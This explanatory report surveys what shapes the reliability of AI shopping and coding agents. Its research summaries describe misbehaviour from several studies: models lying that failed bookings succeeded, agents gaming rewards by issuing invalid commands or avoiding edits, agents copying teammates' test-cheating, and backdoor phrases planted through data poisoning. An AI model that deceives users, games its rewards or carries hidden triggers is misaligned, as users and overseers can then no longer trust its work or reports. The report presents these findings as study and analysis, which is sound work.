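*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity Sonar on 80 shopping questions from the Italian market, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. The study repeated the questions with and without web search and with different descriptions of the buyer, collecting 19,200 answers. The 20% of brands most searched for on Google appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

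Popular brands may deserve some of this advantage, since people may search for them because they are good. A second experiment therefore changed only the names. Four models ranked five real product pages, and one page carried either its true brand and product name or invented ones. That page's average position was 3.21 with the true names and 3.65 with the invented ones.

A better-known brand didn't seem to have an advantage over a less-known one in this experiment. With the same invented product name, the page ranked about equally well under either, and higher than under the invented brand. Models seem to rank a product higher when its brand appears in their training data, which puts companies founded after the training cutoff at a disadvantage. Rewriting the page for AI systems, without changing any facts, raised it by only 0.02 places.

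*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a far larger effect. Three models chose among ten products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. They recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 67 if they had chosen at random. The two results are compatible because even a slight preference for a familiar name can decide every choice when nothing else distinguishes the products. Monaco and colleagues' pages described different products, which gave the models other reasons to choose.

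A preference for familiar names can be reasonable, since a company with a track record is often a safer choice. A person who recognized only one of ten brands might also choose it. The preference does harm when it outweighs facts that matter more to the shopper, such as a lower price. Shoppers can reduce the effect a little by describing what they need. When the question described a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, the link between a brand's popularity and how often it appeared weakened by about a fifth.

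### False and planted data

Most of the false statements a model picks up in pretraining are honest mistakes, but anyone who can publish on the web can also try to plant false statements deliberately. Researchers call this *data poisoning*.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted public discussions could make a model favour one of two named entities. Without any planted text, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted entity 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when planted text made up 0.001% of its training data, and to 73.9% at 0.1%. Later training as an assistant removed more than half of the effect in this model and over 85% in the larger ones, which had up to 1.3 billion parameters. All of these models were far smaller than current commercial ones.

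In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a larger dataset doesn't always reduce the risk from planted documents, even though they make up a smaller share of it. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught a model to produce nonsense whenever a particular phrase appeared, and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

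This is probably because clean text hardly ever contains the phrase, so adding more of it does little to contradict the planted documents. An opinion about a well-known brand, by contrast, competes with everything else people write about that brand. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar hidden behaviour in another of the team's experiments. Producing nonsense is also simple to learn, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a much larger model act against its users in subtler ways. Ordinary tests won't reveal a behaviour that appears only after a phrase the testers don't know.

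### Narrow training data with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the harm from training on insecure code spreads. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

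To find the cause, the researchers changed only the data. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. They concluded that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the answers. Training on code that secretly harms a user seems to teach a model to harm users in general.

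Other teams have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and the models gave harmful answers in up to 40% of cases. Of these, financial advice is closest to what a consumer's agent does. A company that adapts a model for sales should probably worry about training it on conversations in which sellers hide fees, even if it only wants the model to learn a friendly tone.

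One explanation for why harmful training causes broad misbehaviour is that it strengthens a harmful persona the model already picked up in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with such a persona. Suppressing the pattern during training reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases.

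The size of the effect is less certain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies a good deal from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts where it will appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises the usual practice of summarising the answers to a few questions as a single rate. It argues that researchers should measure the change from the original model and compare it with the change after similar but harmless training.

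In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with risky financial advice but found it fragile. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to stop the misbehavior, and further risky examples didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the quick and lasting improvement largely disappeared. The length of the answers had acted much like the word "Fix" in the contract example.

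These objections make the published percentages a poor guide to how a product would behave, but they don't overturn the basic finding, which comes from comparisons with matched data. Mixing in enough good examples may also be a fairly simple way to prevent the effect. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues describe, it appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

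Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, after filtering out bad examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that filtering may not be enough. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they trained a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

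The same thing happened with a more serious trait. The team used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student still gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. When the student trained on solutions to school mathematics problems instead, with all wrong or suspicious ones removed, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

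A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls. The model's answers to number tasks depend on $a+b$, and its preference for owls depends on $b$ alone. Suppose a teacher and a student both start with $a$ and $b$ at zero. Owl training raises the teacher's $b$ to 1, which also changes its number answers from 0 to 1. The student then trains to match those answers, with the loss $(a+b-1)^2$. Training raises both of its parameters equally, to 0.5 each, so its preference for owls rises from 0 to 0.5.

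Cloud and colleagues prove that if a teacher and a student start from the same parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, then imitating the teacher on any data almost always moves the student partly in the same direction. The proof doesn't apply to a different model, because that model may use other parameters for owls. In their experiments, traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, but not between unrelated models.

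Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of all the model's parameters. In their tests on open models, the effect disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended heavily on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out.

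Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model after training all its parameters, so LoRA isn't necessary. They also found it, usually far weaker, between models with different starting points, training text and designs. 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group when teacher and student were the same model, typically by about 35 percentage points. Only 19% did when the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen.

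The risk is therefore greatest when a developer trains a model on the output of a close relative. Tang and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the teacher's numbers can carry the trait. When they replaced those numbers with random ones that kept only the original frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of small models. A filter that checks examples one at a time can't catch this, because each example is harmless on its own.

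### Filtering and documenting data

Filtering helps with faults that are visible in the text, such as false advice or spam, but it can make coverage worse. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, deleting documents made the model worse at the questions those documents answered, and an overly strict filter would have the same effect. Adding sources doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. Five large text collections, compiled in different ways, tended to cover the same facts well or badly, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

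Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety tests should also consider where a model and its data came from. If a developer records which model wrote each batch of text, it can avoid or re-examine any batches written by a model that later turns out to be misaligned. Documentation also helps outside researchers. Kandpal and colleagues could count the relevant documents for BLOOM because its data were public, but they had to estimate the numbers for GPT-3. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on rare facts, had to use a public text collection as a stand-in because most developers still don't disclose what their models trained on.

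### Looking up current information

In *retrieval*, a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Kandpal and colleagues found that this made accuracy depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training. In the German law test, the best-performing system worked out the date of the events and gave the model only the version of the law in force at that time. Open web search was less dependable and made models more likely to apply current law to old cases.

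When a system is given documents to consult, its answers depend on them. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly from memory and added one genuine but outdated document. Without being told to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When the models were told to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that the model had got right.

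The models used retrieved information well, following up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, but they had trouble recognising when a document no longer applied. The researchers showed them the same document and dated the question either before or after the rule changed, but the date alone made little difference. When the researchers also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

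A tariff page should therefore state when its prices expire, as well as when the supplier published it. Search systems can also favor newer documents, but in Ahmed and colleagues' test this reduced errors by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and only when the dates were accurate.

Retrieval doesn't remove the influence of training data either, because the model often writes the search query. In Monaco and colleagues' study, well-known brands had just as large an advantage with web search as without it. On the travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search query included 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned, but only 7% of the least popular. The model can find a brand that isn't in the query only if the search engine returns a page that mentions it.

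## What does learning from its own experience do to a system's reliability?

A system that learns from its own experience helps produce its own training data. The tariff assistant recommended tariff A, so it received bills only from households on A and never corrected its estimate for B. Self-learning can take a system well beyond the examples people gave it, but it can also make an early mistake persist.

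Self-learning takes four main forms, which differ in what changes and when:

| Form | What changes | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, and trial and error | Parameters | Before release | A model sets itself coding tasks and solves them |
| Training on model-written text | Parameters | Before release | A new model learns from an older model's answers |
| Memory and context | Notes and records that the model reads | During use | A chatbot remembers which camera a user owns |
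| Live updates | Parameters | During use | A coding model learns from users' reactions every few hours |

Companies' own documents describe all four in products, although live updates seem to be rare. GPT-6 Astra learned by trial and error and from text that earlier OpenAI models wrote. Composer 2.5, a model for the coding tool Cursor, practised before release in a simulation of the software it would work in, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It earned rewards for brief and elegant output as well as for success.

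Memory is now a standard feature. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot's memory can draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the chatbot may use this memory when it writes a web search. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a similar service, still in research preview, for companies that build agents. It reads an agent's notes and the records of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new set of notes that merges duplicates and replaces outdated entries.

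The clearest example of live updates is Cursor, which releases new versions of its models throughout the day. Cursor describes this as unusual because most providers train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months. Anthropic and OpenAI may train on consumers' chats, depending on their settings, but the results normally reach users in a later release.

### When a program can check the results

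A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules determine who won each one. DeepMind's AlphaZero overtook the best chess programs of its day this way, without studying any human games. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for programming, called Absolute-Zero. A single model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them, and a computer can run the code to check the solution. Mathematics also suits self-learning, because a program can check a formal proof.

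Other tasks have no such referee, and the system has to learn from signs of success such as users' approval. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model answers many questions, trains only on the answers that pass a check, and then gives right and wrong answers in the proportions it saw in training. If the check passes right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then after $k$ rounds

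$$\frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{wrong answers}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{k} \times \text{the ratio at the start}$$

Suppose 60% of the model's answers are right at the start. If users approve of 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, accuracy rises to 67% after one round and 96% after ten. If the wrong answers are more flattering, so that users approve of 80% of them and only 60% of the right ones, accuracy falls to 53% after one round and 8% after ten.

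The calculation simplifies real training, but it shows that a signal can be quite noisy and still improve a system, as long as right answers are more likely to pass than wrong ones. If wrong answers are more likely to pass, each round makes the system worse. A shopper can easily approve a wrong answer, because she sees the flight the agent found but not the cheaper one it missed.

### Training on users' approval

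The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that training on thumbs-up clicks can contribute to flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how much worse the problem could get in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users.

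In one set of conversations, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give a bad rating if the model reported the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes its reply discouraged the trip instead, for example by questioning whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

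The researchers also simulated conversations with a therapy chatbot in which users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Users who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging them, while independent users did not. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

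Selective behaviour of this kind is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than the original. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

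The simulated users were much easier to exploit than most real people, and the largest model in the study had only 27 billion parameters. The therapy results therefore don't show how often a commercial chatbot would target vulnerable users. The booking result is more worrying for consumer agents because it doesn't depend on gullible users. Anyone who can't see what an agent did may give it a good rating for a false report.

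### Live updates at Cursor

Cursor's experience shows that live learning can also work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company updates its Composer model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

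The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they may accumulate if the company can repeat the cycle several times a day. Learning from real users also avoids a weakness of simulations, which can reproduce a programmer's computer much more accurately than they can reproduce the programmer's behavior.

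Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

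Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but is also harder to get away with, because real users complain when the work isn't done. This is a good argument when the faults are ones users notice. Programmers run their code, and whether they keep an edit is a better sign of its quality than whether they liked it at first. But they may also keep an edit with a hidden security flaw for a long time.

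### Forgetting earlier skills

A model that keeps learning can lose what it learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A hypothetical model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this happens. Its answer to an old task is $a$, which should be 1, and its answer to a new task is $a+b$, which should be 3. At first, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. Training only on the new task raises both parameters by 1, to $a$ = 2 and $b$ = 1. The new answer is now right, but the old one has changed from 1 to 2. Training on examples of both tasks would have led to $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 2, which give the right answer to each.

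Mixing in old examples, called *replay*, can greatly reduce how much a model forgets. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and replayed some of the models' own answers to the earlier ones. Without replay, one model with 7 billion parameters lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks. With a replay budget of 10%, it lost 0.65 points. With a budget of 1%, it lost 2.29 points, 46% less than with ordinary replay.

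Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on other people's examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across several tasks and model families, and attributed it mainly to the model learning from its own current answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that how far training moves a model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, predicts how much it forgets.

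Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20% of the time and another, taken from a human demonstration, only 1% of the time. Training it to always give the first answer produces a KL divergence from the original model of log 5, or about 1.6, compared with log 100, or about 4.6, for the demonstrated answer. Both make the model correct, but training on its own answer changes it much less.

The advantage of reinforcement learning also appears in robotics. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks through reinforcement learning, but forgot a lot when the researchers trained them on examples instead. However, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists continual learning among the major open problems in machine learning, and says that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning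 depends on the similarity between tasks.

A system can also lose its safeguards as its skills improve. Shao and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to use a computer by practising on tasks it had recently failed. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. The Absolute-Zero models also became less safe as they practised coding, although their self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Subsequent safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Coding practice doesn't reward a model for keeping its safeguards, so developers need to include safety in the training and test it again afterwards.

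### Model collapse

Researchers worry that training on model-written text will cause errors to accumulate from one generation of models to the next, a problem they call *model collapse*. In a 2024 *Nature* paper that made the problem widely known, Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the one before it. They found that rare cases disappeared first and that later models wrote nonsense.

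Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose 1 home in 100 has electric heating, and a model has learned this proportion exactly. If it writes 100 records for the next model, there is a 37% chance that none of them describes a home with electric heating. A model trained only on those records will never learn that such homes exist, and neither will later models trained the same way.

Averages also drift when each generation learns only from records produced by the previous one. Suppose each generation estimates average electricity use from $n$ = 100 records, and use varies between homes with a standard deviation, $\sigma$, of 1,000 kWh. The first estimate has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or 100 kWh. Each later generation adds a new random error of the same size, so the variance of the error after $G$ generations is $G\sigma^2/n$. After 100 generations, the typical error is 1,000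 kWh.

Now suppose that every generation trains on all the records so far, including the real ones. The new records in generation $g$ are then only one batch among $g$, so their random error counts for only $1/g$ as much, and the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{G^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\times\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The typical error never exceeds 128 kWh, however many generations there are. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies this approach and concludes that even a developer who doesn't separate real data from synthetic data can avoid collapse by keeping all of it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise argues that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than merely delaying it.

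Other researchers are less reassured. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally continue to perform worse than models trained on the same amount of entirely real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It also shows that the loss in performance can be greater for larger models. But a mixture can be worse than real data without models getting steadily worse from one generation to the next. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "model collapse" means, finds that much depends on whether new data replace the old or add to them.

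Recent work hasn't settled how much real data developers need when they train on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data replace all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. However, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small share of synthetic data can cause some decline.

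Models such as GPT-6 Astra are better off than those in the 2024 experiment because their training data still include a lot of human writing and developers can check synthetic answers before using them. For a consumer's agent, total collapse is probably a smaller risk than the gradual loss of data on rare cases, such as unusual households and small suppliers.

### What memory adds

Memory can make a shopping assistant much more useful. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy to control his flashes automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives him a general checklist and leaves him to work out which products are compatible. With memory, it uses stored details of his camera, its waterproof housing and both of his flashes to recommend a specific trigger, and it warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes.

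Memory systems have also become more accurate. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's scores on OpenAI's tests rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following users' preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate over time. It still failed about a quarter of the tests of whether its memory was up to date. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents at the legal software company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks in the company's own tests after they began to remember lessons from earlier sessions.

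However, a model may become more agreeable when it knows the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students made an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. A memory profile of the student increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

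A long conversation may be enough to make some models more agreeable, even if it tells them nothing about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic after reading invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Time also affects users. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Several of the changes in how people and models interacted came mainly from repeated use, and occurred whether or not the model was personalised.

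Memory can also lead a model to agree that something happened when it didn't. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model will confirm something that its memory doesn't contain. A shopping agent that did this might agree that a customer had approved a £500 spending limit when she had never set one.

### When an agent learns the wrong lesson

Agents that keep records of what worked can develop bad habits even when their parameters stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and summarise its successful strategies. When the agent could read these summaries, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

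They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often chose whatever had earned good ratings before, even if it harmed the user or the company. On average, the models did this in 71.8% of cases with the records and in none without them.

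In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to good ratings and began to offer them too readily. A single event had changed its behaviour, which is less likely when a model learns by adjusting its parameters over thousands of examples.

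The researchers then told the models to treat memories as references and to decide each case independently. The rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4%. The added instruction was useful, but not enough to make the agents safe. The 40 cases were designed to tempt the models, so the percentages don't show how often they would make such mistakes in an ordinary business.

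### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent was given a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

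Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled each piece of code as accepted or rejected. An agent that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat had a 94% chance of cheating too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The models' parameters never changed, so the record must have caused the difference.

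Vaid found evidence for two explanations of why agents copy cheats. First, agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Second, the record shows agents a method that works, which may be why rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

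Cheating could also spread through large groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When the record showed a cheat without a label, a warning in the team's chat kept the cheating rate at 20%. When the record labelled the same cheat as accepted, the rate was 82% despite the warning. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted.

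Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation than agents that hadn't (70% compared with 32%). Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% and 32%. A habit that exists only in the context can therefore be much easier to remove than one that training has built into the parameters, provided somebody notices it.

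The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It is unclear how quickly cheating would spread among agents that shop or handle refunds, because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But agents that share a record of successful purchases could copy one another's mistakes in a similar way.

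### Testing a system that keeps changing

A test before release samples a system's behaviour. Suppose an agent completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a serious mistake. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰), so its true rate is probably lower. This reasoning assumes that the agent in use is the same as the agent tested. Once its parameters or notes change, the 300 results come from an earlier version and are useful only to the extent that the new version behaves like it.

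Developers can repeat automatic tests after every update, as Cursor does, but some faults take longer to appear. A customer might discover an exit fee only when she leaves her supplier a year later. By then, a company that updates its model every five hours could have released about 1,750 newer versions. Tests also catch only the faults they cover. Cursor learned from monitoring Composer's use, not from the tests it ran before each release, that Composer was avoiding edits.

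Memory makes testing harder in another way, because every user's agent has different notes. An agent with an empty memory may pass a test that it would fail after 60 rounds of customer service. Developers should also test agents with the kinds of memories that build up over months of use, including misleading ones.

Changes to an agent's memory are easier to undo if the old notes are kept. Anthropic's dreaming process leaves them intact, so a developer can run the same tasks with the old and new notes and discard the new ones if the agent does worse. But developers can also let the process update an agent's memory without reviewing the changes first.

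## What else does reliability depend on?

An agent can behave differently from one day to the next even if its parameters and notes stay the same, because its answers also depend on the computers that run the model, the software around it, how long it reasons, and which version the provider is running. The European Law Institute's list of factors partly allowed for this by including computing power and programming.

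### Variation between identical requests

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the software running the model picks among them. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so two identical requests should get identical answers.

In practice, models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which an open Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 saying "Queens, New York" and 8 saying "New York City".

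Rounding can cause a model to give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

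After Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The fix makes a model more consistent but not more accurate.

Anyone who compares two versions of a model has to allow for this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023 in which a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. A smaller difference between versions could easily be noise.

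### Serving faults

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not retrained the models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8%, to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many poor answers while others noticed nothing.

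Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It was especially hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Because the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, users' complaints looked random and pointed to no single cause. A customer would have had good evidence of a decline but would have been wrong to blame it on how Anthropic trained Claude.

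### Tools and the software around the model

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same questions under three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a checker, and one made the model write a complete plan before it started. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, while that of GPT-5.5 differed by only 6 points.

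The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so some of the gap may be due to the tools rather than to how the scaffold organised the work. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

Scaffolds matter much less on some other tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming agents, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models performed best under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, consistency was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research, and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, in which they carry out tasks on websites. The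 figure for web tasks is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58, but these tasks are the most like shopping.

The software around a model can also affect whether it obeys rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about how banks must treat customers. One of them, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% correctly when the software included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. It ranked first of the four with the reviewer and last with the search, though the exact ranks mean little because the differences between models ranked next to each other were within the margin of error. Another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, did about equally well in every set-up. A bank that tested a model in one set-up and deployed it in another could get a different compliance rate from the one it measured.

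### How long the model reasons

Reasoning before answering changes what a model can do with the same parameters. For example, Calderon and colleagues found that it helps models recall rare facts they have stored. But reasoning takes time and computing power, and the company that runs the product usually decides how much the model reasons by default.

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. Meanwhile, a bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains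 that Claude kept working but increasingly forgot the reasons for what it was doing. The API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to access the same models, was unaffected.

### New versions under an old name

A provider can also replace the model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten successive releases in nineteen months. A change in behaviour may then come from new training, but a business that built its product on the old release didn't choose the new one and may not know about it.

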